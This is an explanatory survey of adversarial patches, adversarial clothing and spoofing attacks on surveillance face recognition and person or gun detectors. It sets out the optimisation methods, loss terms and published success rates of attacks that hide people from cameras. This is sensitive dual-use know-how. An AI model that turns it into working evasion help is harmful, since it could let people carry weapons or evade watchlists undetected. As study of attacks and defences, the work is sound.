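# Adversarial patches and spoofing attacks on face recognition and weapon detection in video surveillance

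## How security cameras detect people, faces and weapons, and how they can be fooled

Automated video surveillance uses software to find people, faces or objects in security camera images. Police forces use it for live facial recognition, which compares the face of each passer-by with a watchlist of enrolled faces. Schools, hospitals and shops use it for visual gun detection, which raises an alarm when a firearm comes into view. Both use neural networks, programs that learn their task from example images. Researchers have known since 2013 that someone can compute changes to an image that make such a network err. An adversarial patch puts such a change into physical form, as a printed or worn pattern computed to make a model fail when it comes into a camera's view. A presentation attack, or spoofing, is an older and simpler method in which the attacker shows the camera a photograph, screen,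 mask or disguise to defeat face recognition.

Both kinds of system are in regular use. London's Metropolitan Police check faces against a watchlist of about 17,000 people, and in the year to September 2025 they scanned more than 3 million faces with 10 false alerts, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). In Maryland, a gun detector runs on more than 7,000 school cameras, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). London's rate of about one false alert per 300,000 faces is very low, but it comes from crowds of people who were mostly going about their day, and it doesn't count wanted people the system missed. It is therefore little guide to how the software performs when someone tries to fool it.

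### From the camera to the alert

A camera turns light into pixels, and the camera or recorder then compresses the video, which discards fine detail to save space. Whether enough facial detail remains depends on distance, focus and light. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), written for a pilot on the railways, gives the usual requirement as 20 to 100 pixels between the centres of the eyes and estimates that a typical 2-megapixel camera can cover three or four people side by side. If there are more faces than the computer can handle, the software skips frames to catch up and can miss a wanted person.

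The next stage is the object detector, a model that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a class (such as "person" or "face") and a confidence score. According to *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), each box also has a position, height and width, and some models add an "objectness" score for whether the box contains anything. Detectors usually produce several overlapping boxes for the same object, so most then run non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes those that overlap it too much.

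A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame, so that a person crossing the view becomes one track instead of a string of unrelated detections. According to the same survey, two or three frames a second are enough to monitor people on foot, so the software gets 10 to 15 chances to detect someone who is in view for five seconds. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) mainly criticize the research on attacks because much of it measures success one frame at a time, even though an attack that hides a person in one frame may achieve little if the system recovers the person's identity later.

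After detecting a face, a watchlist system crops it and passes it to a face matcher. This model turns the image into a list of numbers, called an embedding (the police call it a biometric template), and compares it with the embeddings stored for the watchlist. If the similarity is high enough, the system sends an alert with the camera image and the watchlist photograph side by side. An officer then compares them and decides whether they match, according to the British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition*. British Transport Police do not allow action on an alert alone. Embeddings are specific to the algorithm that made them, so a force that changes its algorithm has to recompute the embeddings for its whole watchlist from the original photographs.

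A gun-detection product has no face matcher or watchlist, so an accessory designed to confuse a face matcher does not affect it. Omnilert, the American vendor whose software runs on the Maryland cameras, describes how its product works in *What Is Visual Gun Detection*. The software first finds a person, then searches for a firearm near the body, while also recognising harmless objects such as phones and tools. It follows the suspected gun over several frames before it sends an alert with a still image and a short clip to a human reviewer. Requiring a detection to recur over several frames before raising an alarm is known as temporal confirmation.

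### Two thresholds

These systems make decisions by comparing a score with a threshold. A detector keeps a box if its confidence score exceeds the confidence threshold. With an illustrative threshold of 0.5, it keeps a box that scores 0.82 and drops one that scores 0.31. The operator normally sees no trace of a dropped box, so a missed detection looks the same as an empty scene. An attacker only has to lower the score from 0.82 to 0.49, not to zero, for the detector to drop the box.

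A common way to compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses two to show the arithmetic. If the stored face is $(3,4)$ and the passer-by's face is $(4,3)$, the similarity is $(12+12)/(5\times5)=0.96$. For a second passer-by at $(5,0)$, it is $15/25=0.6$. With a threshold of 0.7, only the first passer-by triggers an alert.

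In a real example from the BBC's *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says*, a correspondent let the Metropolitan Police add her photograph to their system and then walked past the cameras. The system matched her with a score of 0.7. Officers said they treat anything below 0.64 as unreliable and delete the image, so even a willing subject was only 0.06 above the threshold. This was a single test with one person, and the BBC does not explain the scale, which may differ between products.

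With a lower threshold, police catch more wanted people but also stop more innocent ones. British Transport Police track both effects. Their true recognition rate is the share of passes by watchlisted people that produce a correct alert. Their false alert rate is the number of false alerts divided by the number of people processed, which they say should be 0.1% or less in most scenarios. The false alert rate is easy to measure during an ordinary deployment, but the recognition rate is hard to measure because nobody knows which wanted people walked by. The force therefore puts volunteers from its own staff on a test list and has them walk through the zone. These volunteers are not trying to avoid recognition, so a good result doesn't show that the system would recognize people who are.

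### Why a small pattern can move a score so far

Neural networks learn by following slopes. During training, the software works out for every internal weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, adjusts all the weights slightly in the helpful direction, and repeats. This works because the network is differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how its output responds to a tiny change in any of its parts. The pixels are among those parts. An attacker who has a copy of the model can therefore leave the weights alone and calculate the slope for each pixel instead. The full list of slopes is the gradient, and following it shows which way to change every pixel at once. In symbols, the attacker looks for

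$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta} L(x+\delta)$$

where $x$ is the image, $\delta$ is the change to it, and $L$ is a number that gets smaller as the model comes closer to the desired mistake.

Suppose a pattern covers 1,000 pixels, and changing any one of them by half its full range moves a detector's score by only 0.0005, up for some pixels and down for others. Random changes mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by a total of about 0.016. If every change is chosen to lower the score, the total is 0.5, about 30 times as much, and the box that scored 0.82 now scores 0.32. Real networks are not linear, so an attacker has to recalculate the slopes many times while adjusting the pattern. Still, the example shows why a shirt with an ordinary busy pattern rarely hides its wearer, while one with a computed pattern might.

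The other half of the explanation is how far the influence of a pixel reaches. A network computes many intermediate numbers, or features, each tied to a position in the picture, and the receptive field of a feature is the region of pixels that can affect it. *PatchGuard* (2020) reports an attack with a patch covering 3% of an image and traces its success partly to these regions. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, each feature depends on an area of 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the 224-by-224 images the network usually takes. *DetectorGuard* (2021) gives a formula for the damage: along each side of the picture, a patch can corrupt at most

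$$\left\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s} \right\rceil$$

features, where $p$ is the width of the patch, $r$ the width of the receptive field, and $s$ the spacing between neighbouring features. A 3% patch on a 224-pixel image is about 39 pixels wide. With ResNet-50's spacing of 32 pixels the formula gives 17, but the image has room for only 7 features along a side, so the patch can reach all 49 of them. If instead the receptive field were 17 pixels wide and the spacing 8, the patch could reach 7 of 26 along a side, or about 7% of the total.

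Pixels near the centre of a feature's receptive field affect it far more than those at the edge, so a patch can reach a feature without controlling it. But conventional networks simply average their features, as *PatchGuard* points out, so a few very large values can outweigh many normal ones.

Fast object detectors have the same problem. In YOLO, a family of detectors that process the whole image in a single pass, the final unit responsible for each location has a receptive field that spans the entire image, according to *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019). A pattern outside a person's box can therefore affect that box. One remedy is to shrink the receptive fields, but this makes the detector less accurate, especially on large objects, because it can no longer use the surroundings.

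Detectors are still not trivial to attack. *DPatch* (2018) found that patches computed against image classifiers, which only name what a picture shows, did not fool an object detector, because a detector locates objects before classifying them. Only a patch computed against both steps worked. A pattern that works digitally may also fail in the physical world. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) lists the obstacles: printing loses fine detail, the light changes, bodies bend and move, and several cameras may view the same person from different angles. The invisible changes that fool a network digitally do not survive these conditions, so physical patches tend to be large and conspicuous. Attackers compensate by computing the pattern over many simulated views at once, which weakens its effect in any single view.

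### Kinds of attack

The simplest way to sort the attacks is by what the attacker wants.

| Goal | Model under attack | Result if it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiding | Object detector | The detector misses an object that is present |
| False alarm | Object detector | The detector reports an object that is absent |
| Dodging | Face matcher | An enrolled person passes without a match |
| Impersonation | Face matcher | The system matches a person to someone else's face |

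Some attacks don't fit well in the table. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe attacks on trackers that swap two people's identities while every box stays correct. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues include attacks that overload the clean-up step with false boxes until the detector falls behind the video.

Dodging face recognition is generally easier than impersonating someone, because any wrong result will do, while impersonation requires a match to a particular person. Dodging also matters more for watchlists. Impersonating someone else can open a door controlled by face recognition, but impersonating someone on a watchlist would only trigger an alert meant for that person.

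Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model, including its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and probes it with one image after another. Recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 tries, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute, NIST (2025). In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the pattern on a different model and hopes it also fools the target. This can work because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes, but transferring a pattern from one detector design to another remains difficult.

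Transfer attacks are probably the most realistic of these for surveillance. A passer-by doesn't see the system's scores, so can't use them to refine an attack, and a white-box attack requires a copy of the same model. White-box results are still useful as a worst case. NIST also insists on testing with adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs knowing the defence, because researchers in this field have a history of publishing defences that fail against the first stronger attack.

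In 2019, a printed patch hid a person from a detector. Later work used whole garments, glasses and hats, as well as heated or insulating materials aimed at thermal cameras. Attacks on face recognition also use photographs, screens, masks, wigs and make-up. Some of these methods exploit the model, while others imitate or cover a face. An adversarial patch exploits the model because its pattern is designed using the model's gradient, and to a human it usually looks like nothing in particular. A photograph of someone else's face needs no gradient because it works by resembling that face. It would have much the same effect on any accurate matcher that lacks a liveness check, the software or hardware that decides whether a face is real and present.

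Official definitions do not separate adversarial patches from spoofing (presentation attacks). ISO/IEC (2023), the international standard for testing liveness checks, defines a presentation attack as showing an artefact or human characteristics to a biometric sensor in a way "intended to interfere with system policy". Printed glasses computed to confuse a face matcher are therefore both an adversarial patch and a presentation attack. A patterned shirt that hides its wearer from a person detector is not a presentation attack, because a person detector does not measure biometric characteristics. NIST classifies attacks differently. Its real-world examples of adversarial evasion include more than 80,000 attempts to fool the ID.me identity service in the second half of 2020. In some of these, people wore masks or showed images and videos of other people, which requires no knowledge of the model.

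Someone who breaks into the network and replaces the video needs neither a patch nor a mask. That is ordinary computer intrusion, which has its own defences. The liveness standard covers only attacks at the capture device, according to the IEC's summary of the document (IEC, 2023).

### How researchers measure success

Detector studies mostly report average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. A detection counts as right if its box overlaps the true one by more than a set amount. For example, suppose a picture contains four people and a detector returns four boxes, which in order of confidence are right, right, wrong and right. The precision at each correct box is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the missed person contributes zero, so AP is $(1+1+0.75+0)/4$, or about 69 out of 100. If a patch then removes the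 second box, AP falls to about 42. Definitions vary, and many studies also average over object classes or several overlap requirements. AP covers all confidence thresholds, while an installed camera uses only one, so a fall of 27 points does not mean that a person has a 27% chance of going undetected.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the attack produces the intended error, and it means very little without a definition of a trial. If a person wearing a patch walks through ten frames and the detector misses them in eight, ASR counted by frames is 80%. Counted by walks, it is 0% if a single detection raises the alarm and 100% if the system requires three detections. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues make the same point about a similar measure, and cite a study that counted success only when the attack removed every box in the image.

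Liveness checks have their own pair of error rates.

- APCER, the attack presentation classification error rate, is the share of attacks that the check accepts as real faces. If it accepts 10 of 200 photographs, APCER is 5%.
- BPCER, the bona fide presentation classification error rate, is the share of real faces that it rejects as attacks. If it rejects 15 of 500 real people, BPCER is 3%.
- ACER is the average of the two, here 4%.

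Lowering one of the two rates tends to raise the other, as with misses and false alerts on a watchlist. ACER is the average of the two, so it doesn't show how high each one is. An ACER of 4% could mean that 8% of attacks get through and no real users are rejected.

Averaging over types of attack is even more misleading. ISO/IEC give the example of two liveness checks, each facing ten types of fake. One stops nine types every time and the tenth never, so it catches 90% of the fakes overall. The other catches 85% of every type. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth type gets past it every time. The standard therefore has testers rate each type separately.

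## A printed patch that hides a person from a detector

The first patch against an object detector, *DPatch*, existed only as a computer file, a small computed square added to the corner of test pictures. It lowered the average precision (AP) of Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of a picture and then classifies them, from 75.1 to 2.9 across 20 kinds of object. DPatch ignored the limit on how bright a pixel can be, so no printer or screen could have reproduced its colours. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) enforced the limit and also varied the square's position, angle and size. Under these conditions, DPatch lowered YOLOv3's AP only from 55.4 to 39.6, which they consider little better than the effect of a random image. Their own method lowered it to 13.8 under the same conditions, so patches that respect the limit are harder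 to compute but still possible.

Earlier researchers had fooled detectors with physical objects, mostly altered stop signs. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) presented what they believe was the first such attack on person detection. Researchers still compare new patches with theirs, but it targeted YOLOv2, which was already out of date when the paper appeared, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

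### One pattern for many people

Stop signs are easy targets because they all look alike. An attacker can work from a picture of one sign and knows exactly where on it the pattern will go. People are harder targets because they differ in clothing, skin colour, size and pose, look different from behind, and appear against many kinds of background. A person also has no obvious place for a patch.

Thys and colleagues dealt with this by computing a single patch against many photographs at once. They used the INRIA collection, mostly full-length pictures of pedestrians, and had full access to the detector, YOLOv2. They first ran the detector on the plain photographs to get a box around each person. Their program then pasted the patch, which began as random colours, at the same relative position in every box and ran the detector again. It used the gradient to adjust the patch so that the detector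 became less confident, and repeated this many times.

The program minimised a sum of three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{obj}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}} + \alpha L_{\text{nps}}$$

The first term, $L_{\text{obj}}$, is the highest score the detector gives to any candidate box in the picture. YOLOv2 divides a picture into cells of 32 by 32 pixels and proposes five boxes for each cell, so a picture 416 pixels square yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidates. To hide a person, the patch must bring every candidate around that person below the confidence threshold. Suppose three of them score 0.82, 0.74 and 0.30, and the threshold is 0.5. Lowering only the first doesn't hide the person, because the detector then keeps the second. If the program always lowers whichever score is currently highest, it eventually brings them all below the threshold.

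YOLOv2 gives each box an objectness score for whether it contains any object, and a class score for each kind of object. Thys and colleagues tried lowering the objectness score, the "person" class score, or the product of the two.

The second term is total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

$$L_{\text{tv}}=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{v_{i,j}^2+h_{i,j}^2}$$

Here $v_{i,j}$ is the difference between the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ and the one below it, and $h_{i,j}$ is the difference between that pixel and the one to its right. Total variation is zero for a patch of one color and very high for one that looks like television static. Without this term, the program could produce a speckled pattern whose effect depends on single pixels, which a camera would blur together.

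The third term is a printability score, which Thys and colleagues took from earlier work on glasses that fool face recognition:

$$L_{\text{nps}}=\sum_{p\in P}\min_{c\in C}|p-c|$$

For each pixel $p$ of the patch $P$, the printability term measures the distance to the nearest colour in $C$, the set of colours that a printer can produce. If the pattern calls for a shade of 0.9 and the closest printable shade is 0.7, that pixel adds 0.2 to the total. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much printability and smoothness count relative to fooling the detector. Both terms rule out some patterns that would work better as digital files, but they make the patch more likely to work once printed.

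### Why a patch has to work in many views at once

A patch computed for one exact arrangement of pixels can fail when that arrangement changes slightly. In the earlier example, a pattern of 1,000 pixels lowered a box's score by 0.5, from 0.82 to 0.32. If the person holding the patch turns it slightly, so that a quarter of the pixels raise the score instead of lowering it, the total reduction halves to 0.25. The box then scores 0.57, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the detector keeps it.

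The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Instead of optimising the pattern for one view, the attacker optimises its average effect over a range of random changes:

$$P^*=\arg\min_P\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L(A(P,x,t))\big]$$

$A(P,x,t)$ is photograph $x$ with patch $P$ pasted in after a random change $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over photographs and changes. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the program estimates it from a new random sample in each round. Thys and colleagues randomly rotated and scaled the patch, changed its brightness and contrast, and added noise to imitate a camera.

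Athalye and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ordinary adversarial images stopped working after minor changes of viewpoint. By averaging over such changes, they made a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many sides, and a baseball that it labelled an espresso in 59 of 100. They found that a wider range of changes generally requires a more visible pattern, and they warn that the method is not guaranteed to work outside the range the attacker chose.

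That warning applies to the 2019 patch, whose random changes did not include perspective or the folding of cloth. Thys and colleagues left both for future work. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) used their code to make a pattern and tested it on a printed shirt, where the pattern succeeded against YOLOv2 in only 18% of cases.

### What the 2019 experiment measured

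Thys and colleagues tested their patches on INRIA photographs they had set aside, again pasting them in digitally with random changes. They reported recall, the share of people present that the detector finds, at a confidence threshold of 0.4.

| Patch in the photographs | Recall |
| --- | --- |
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Computed to lower the class score | 77.58% |
| Computed to lower the product of both scores | 39.31% |
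| Computed to lower the objectness score | 26.46% |

Thys and colleagues used YOLOv2's own boxes on the plain photographs as the correct answers, so the 100% in the first row was guaranteed and doesn't mean that the detector found everyone. The same is true of the starting figure in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), which reports that this attack lowers average precision from 100 to 25.5.

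Random noise is the more useful baseline. The detector lost 13 percentage points when a meaningless square covered part of each person. It lost another 61 with the best computed patch, so most of the drop came from the pattern. The patch that attacked only the class score was just 10 points better than noise. Thys and colleagues found that lowering this score tended to make the detector report some other object instead, and one of their patches that used the class score ended up looking like a teddy bear. They expected such a patch to transfer poorly to detectors that had not been trained to recognize teddy bears.

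They treat the fall in recall as the share of alarms that the patch lets someone avoid. This holds only for a system that gets a single picture of each person. A camera that films someone for several seconds has many chances to detect them. Misses in successive frames are not independent, so these numbers aren't enough to calculate how often a person would cross the camera's whole view undetected.

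Thys and colleagues then printed a patch on cardboard and filmed people holding it. They wrote that it seemed to work "quite well" if the person held it in the right position. They published a video and some stills but did not report a success rate, how many people or frames they had filmed, how performance changed with distance, or how a printed square of noise performed under the same conditions. The demonstration established only that a printed patch could hide a person from a live detector at least some of the time.

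The patch also did not work well against other detectors. Thys and colleagues report poor results against Faster R-CNN. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) reports that patches made for YOLOv2 do not transfer well to YOLOv3, which is better at finding small objects and can give one object several labels.

### What printing, light and distance do to a patch

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured how much of a patch's effect is lost in printing, which Thys and colleagues had not done. They tested objects such as a cup and a stop sign instead of people. Without a patch, two detectors found the objects with an average confidence of 0.97. Digital patches lowered this to 0.66. The same patches, printed on an industrial printer that costs about $35,000, lowered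 it only to 0.90, so printing removed more than three quarters of the effect.

Biton and colleagues also found that 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital patches and photographs of the printed ones. But 78% of pixels also differed between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart, so the size of the changes is more informative. The largest change to any pixel averaged 221 on a scale of 0 to 255 for the printed patches, and 75 for the unchanged scene. The two attack methods they used, DPatch and Lee and Kolter's, have no printability term, so a patch optimized with one might lose less when printed.

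Lighting can also change how well a printed patch works, in ways that digital tests miss. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, put a printed patch among household objects, changed the lighting, and then tried to reproduce each change digitally. Tilting or resizing the patch had similar effects in both versions, but coloured light did not. In one comparison, YOLOv3 had an AP of 40 in the real scene and only 14 in the digital imitation, so a digital test would have greatly exaggerated the danger. When overexposure washed out the brightest parts of the real scene, the detector did as well as with no patch, but brightening the picture digitally had no such effect. The results come from one indoor scene, and the model that imitated the coloured light learned from only 23 pictures, so a better simulation might close part of the gap.

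Distance changes how a patch looks to a camera, as well as making it smaller. According to Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, most attackers simulate a distant person by shrinking the picture. In reality, air scatters some of the light and shifts the colours, the lens and sensor blur fine detail, and the camera then sharpens the picture and adjusts its contrast. They blame this mismatch for the weakness of earlier patches at medium and long range. Some recent patches still work best at short range. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), the printed patch was most effective at 1 to 1.5 metres, much closer than most security cameras are to the people they film.

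Random changes during optimisation help with many of these problems, but they don't show how well the finished patch works. *AdvScene* (2026) points out that the pattern is fixed once printed, and its effect depends on the person's pose and distance, the camera's movement and the surroundings.

### The same patch on six cameras

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the image signal processor, which earlier attacks had ignored. This built-in software turns a camera's sensor data into a finished picture by filling in missing colours, removing noise, and correcting the white balance and contrast, and each manufacturer does this differently. When Wei and colleagues photographed the same scene with several devices, the detector's confidence varied a great deal for a person with a patch but hardly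 changed for a person without one.

They therefore trained a neural network to imitate this processing, with six adjustable settings. Because the imitation is differentiable, an attacker can calculate slopes through it as well as through the detector. The program alternated between two tasks. It first changed the patch to hide people better, and then changed the camera settings to make them as visible as possible again. In effect it was looking for

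$$P^*=\arg\min_P\ \max_{\Theta}\ s\big(x,f_\Theta(P)\big)$$

where $f_\Theta$ is the imitation camera with settings $\Theta$, and $s$ is the detector's confidence that photograph $x$, with the processed patch in it, contains a person. Expectation over transformation looks for a patch that works on the average camera. This method looks for one that still works on the least favourable camera.

For the physical test, Wei and colleagues photographed one person carrying each patch, taking 20 photographs with each of two cameras and four phones. The detector was YOLOv5, with a confidence threshold of 0.25 according to their project page. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of photographs in which the detector missed the person.

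| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Thys and colleagues | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 17.5% |
| Wei and colleagues, no camera model | 55% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% | 70% |
| Wei and colleagues, random camera settings | 75% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 50% | 68.3% |
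| Wei and colleagues, least favourable settings | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% | 95.8% |

Modelling the camera accounts for about a third of the rise from 17.5% to 95.8%. The new patch reached 70% without a camera model, and the model added the other 26 points. That gain came from optimising against the worst case. Simply randomising the camera settings gave 68.3%, a difference of only two photographs out of 120 from the result without a camera model.

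The older patch probably did poorly partly because the detector was newer. Even when Wei and colleagues added the patch to images digitally, it hid only 20% of people from YOLOv5, compared with 7% for random noise. That test used a very low confidence threshold, which makes hiding harder, so the 20% figure is not directly comparable with those in the table.

Another result shows how misleading average precision can be. In the digital test, T-SEA, an attack from 2023, lowered YOLOv5's AP to 21.2, while Wei and colleagues' patch lowered it only to 37.7. Yet T-SEA hid 44.5% of people and Wei and colleagues' patch hid 54.4%. T-SEA's AP was lower because it made the detector draw many extra boxes, which counted as false detections. In the physical test, T-SEA failed every time on five of the six devices and succeeded in one photograph in 20 on the sixth.

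So an attacker who doesn't know the camera can still do well, at least in a small test with one person carrying the patch. But Wei and colleagues knew the detector, which matters more than the choice of camera. They computed the patch on the same YOLOv5 model that they tested it against. When they retrained the detector on examples of the patch, the attack's success rate fell from 95.8% to zero, and AP on ordinary pictures dropped by only 0.4. The retrained detector's AP was higher with the patch present (96.3) than without it (84.6), probably because it had learned to treat the pattern as a sign of a person. Retraining protected well against a known patch, but this result is little evidence that it would protect against a new one computed on the retrained model.

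None of the six devices was a surveillance camera. Surveillance cameras compress video heavily, but this may not weaken the attack much, since JPEG compression only reduced its success rate to 93.3%. *DAP* (Guesmi et al., 2024) comes closest to testing a real installation. Its patch, designed to tolerate creases in clothing, succeeded 65% of the time against YOLOv3-tiny, a small detector running on smart cameras. By then, other researchers had replaced the single patch with patterns covering a whole garment, mainly to make the attack work from more angles.

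### Cameras at night

By day, many surveillance cameras use a filter to keep infrared light away from the sensor. At night they disable the filter and light the scene with infrared lamps, which people can't see. In *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems*, Niu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain that the sensor's red, green and blue channels respond almost equally to this light, so the picture has no colour. Most dyed fabrics also reflect infrared light about equally, so their patterns fade, and a brightly checked shirt can look plain and pale. A patch that depends on printed colours would therefore probably do little at night, although Niu and colleagues did not test one.

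They instead changed how strongly different parts of the clothing reflected infrared light. They chose the arrangement with a black-box search that tried many arrangements on simulated bodies in different poses, kept the ones that lowered the detector's confidence most, and recombined them.

Niu and colleagues then photographed people from all sides at distances of 3 to 5 metres. A standard version of YOLOv5 detected 98% of people in ordinary clothes. The computed arrangement had an average success rate of 87.93%, against 31.52% for a plain control that changed the clothing's reflection without a computed pattern. Success rose from 76% at 3 metres to 96% at 5, and they infer that the attack is relevant to real surveillance cameras, which are usually further away. This is plausible but untested. The detector's confidence in people wearing ordinary clothes fell from 0.89 to 0.72 over that range,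 so some of the improvement may come from the detector performing worse at longer distances.

Printing usually weakens an attack, but this one did better in the physical world than in simulation, where it hid 56% of people from the same detector. The two tests used different poses and viewpoints, so the result doesn't show that real conditions made the attack stronger. The attack needs only light and dark areas, so it has no colours for a printer or camera to distort, and it relies on an arrangement of lamps and lens that most night cameras share. It would therefore probably survive a change of camera better than a printed colour pattern. As defences, Niu and colleagues suggest moving the lamps, though this would make the camera bulkier, or retraining the detector on examples of the attack.

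The effect on a different detector is harder to predict. The search needed the detector's scores for thousands of simulated pictures, which a passer-by cannot get from an installed system, and the physical test used the same standard YOLOv5. Niu and colleagues also trained a second version further on 13,000 night-time frames of 13 people, which made it much easier to fool. In simulation, randomly chosen arrangements of light and dark hid 13% of people from the standard version and 80% from the retrained one. They attribute this to the lack of variety in infrared pictures, where nearly everyone's clothes look the same.

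## Clothing patterns that work from many angles

A flat patch has two problems on a shirt that matter much less on cardboard. Cloth folds, which distorts the pattern into shapes the attacker never tried, and people turn, which reduces a chest patch to a narrow strip from the side and hides it from behind. Researchers addressed folding first, in 2020, and turning later. Garments from 2025 and 2026 handle both fairly well in tests, but the tests are small and mostly use a detector that the attacker already had.

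### The first garments, 2020 to 2023

*Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* dealt with folds by measuring them. The researchers filmed a person in a shirt printed with a checkerboard, found the corners of the squares in each frame, and worked out how far each corner had moved between frames. To fill in the movement of the cloth between the corners, they used a thin-plate spline, a standard formula for bending a picture smoothly:

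$$\Delta(x,y)=a_0+a_1x+a_2y+\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,U(r_i),\qquad U(r)=r^2\log r$$

Here $\Delta$ is how far the point at $(x,y)$ moves sideways, and $r_i$ is the point's distance from corner $i$. A similar formula gives the movement up or down. The first three terms can only shift, stretch or slant the print as a whole, which is roughly what happens to a piece of card. The sum adds the bending, with one weight $c_i$ for each corner. The program applied this warp while computing the pattern, along with the usual random changes in size, angle and light.

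The printed shirt succeeded against YOLOv2 in 57% of cases, compared with 74% in simulation. Thys and colleagues' patch succeeded in 18% of cases when worn on a shirt. But the printed shirt worked only from the front, according to *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

In 2022, Hu, Huang and colleagues replaced the single patch with a repeating pattern called Adversarial Texture. Their program treats opposite edges of the pattern as joined. In each round, it selects a random piece and changes the colours so that this piece lowers the detector's score. After many rounds, any piece lowers the score, so the tailor can cut the cloth anywhere, and some of the pattern always faces the camera as the wearer turns.

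In 2023, some of the same researchers began computing the pattern on a 3D model of a clothed body. Software wraps the pattern around the model, and a simulated camera can view it from any side. The rendering is differentiable, so the program can still use the gradient to adjust the colours. Most later work uses some version of this method. The researchers also tried to make the pattern on their garment, AdvCaT, look like ordinary camouflage.

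These garments are now outdated, but researchers still use them for comparison. *AdvReal* (2025) printed several older patterns on tops and trousers and tested them against YOLOv5, with about 37 photographs at each distance. In good light, Adversarial Texture hid the wearer in 97% of photographs at 2 metres, 82% at 3 and 21% at 4. The figures for Thys and colleagues' patch were 81%, 35% and 27%. The test did not include ordinary clothes for comparison, so something other than the patterns may explain some of the success at 2 metres.

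### Patterns computed on a simulated body

*AdvReal* also introduced a garment with a pattern that a program computes in two settings at once. In one, the program pastes the pattern flat onto photographs of real people, who differ in build, pose and dress. In the other, it wraps the pattern around a 3D figure in a shirt and trousers, adds folds, and matches the light on the figure to a street scene. It then adjusts the pattern to lower the sum of the detection scores from the two settings. In each round it also randomly disturbs the detector's inner layers, so that the pattern doesn't depend too much on the quirks of one network. The success rate in simulation was already 87% without the folds, matched light and disturbance, which together raised it to 94%.

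In the physical test, people wore the printed clothes at 2, 3 and 4 metres from the camera. *AdvReal* does not give the number of wearers. Clothes with a pattern computed against YOLOv5 and tested on the same detector hid the wearer in 84%, 95% and 97% of photographs in good light, and in at least 91% in poor light. In separate videos of people turning on the spot, success was highest from the front and back and lower from the side, where less of the pattern shows. The 70.13% success rate against the much newer YOLOv12 comes from the simulation, although the abstract describes it as a result "in physical scenarios".

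A bigger problem with these rates is how success is defined. *AdvReal* counts the wearer as hidden unless the detector draws a sufficiently confident box that overlaps the true one by at least 50% (the area the boxes share, divided by the area they cover together), so a box of the wrong size can count as a miss. In simulation, a pattern computed against Faster R-CNN succeeded 99.57% of the time by this rule. When a 10% overlap was enough to count as a detection, success fell to 6.71%, which means the detector still reported a person in roughly the right place in more than nine pictures out of ten. For YOLOv2, the rate fell less, from 87% to 45%. When the rule required 90% overlap, even a plain white garment counted as a success against YOLOv2 71% of the time.

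*AdvReal* focuses on self-driving cars, which need an accurately drawn box to judge where a pedestrian is. A badly drawn box matters much less in a security system that only needs to detect that someone is there. Many clothing studies use the 50% rule, so their rates probably overstate how often a wearer would go unnoticed.

Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, built a pattern from a mosaic of small tiles. Their program adjusts the shapes on each tile and chooses which tile goes where. A tile is either in a place or not, so this choice has no gradient to follow. The program therefore keeps a probability for every tile in every place. It renders the garment with the likeliest tiles (after adding some random noise) but calculates gradients as if it had used the probabilities themselves, which it gradually pushes towards 0 or 1.

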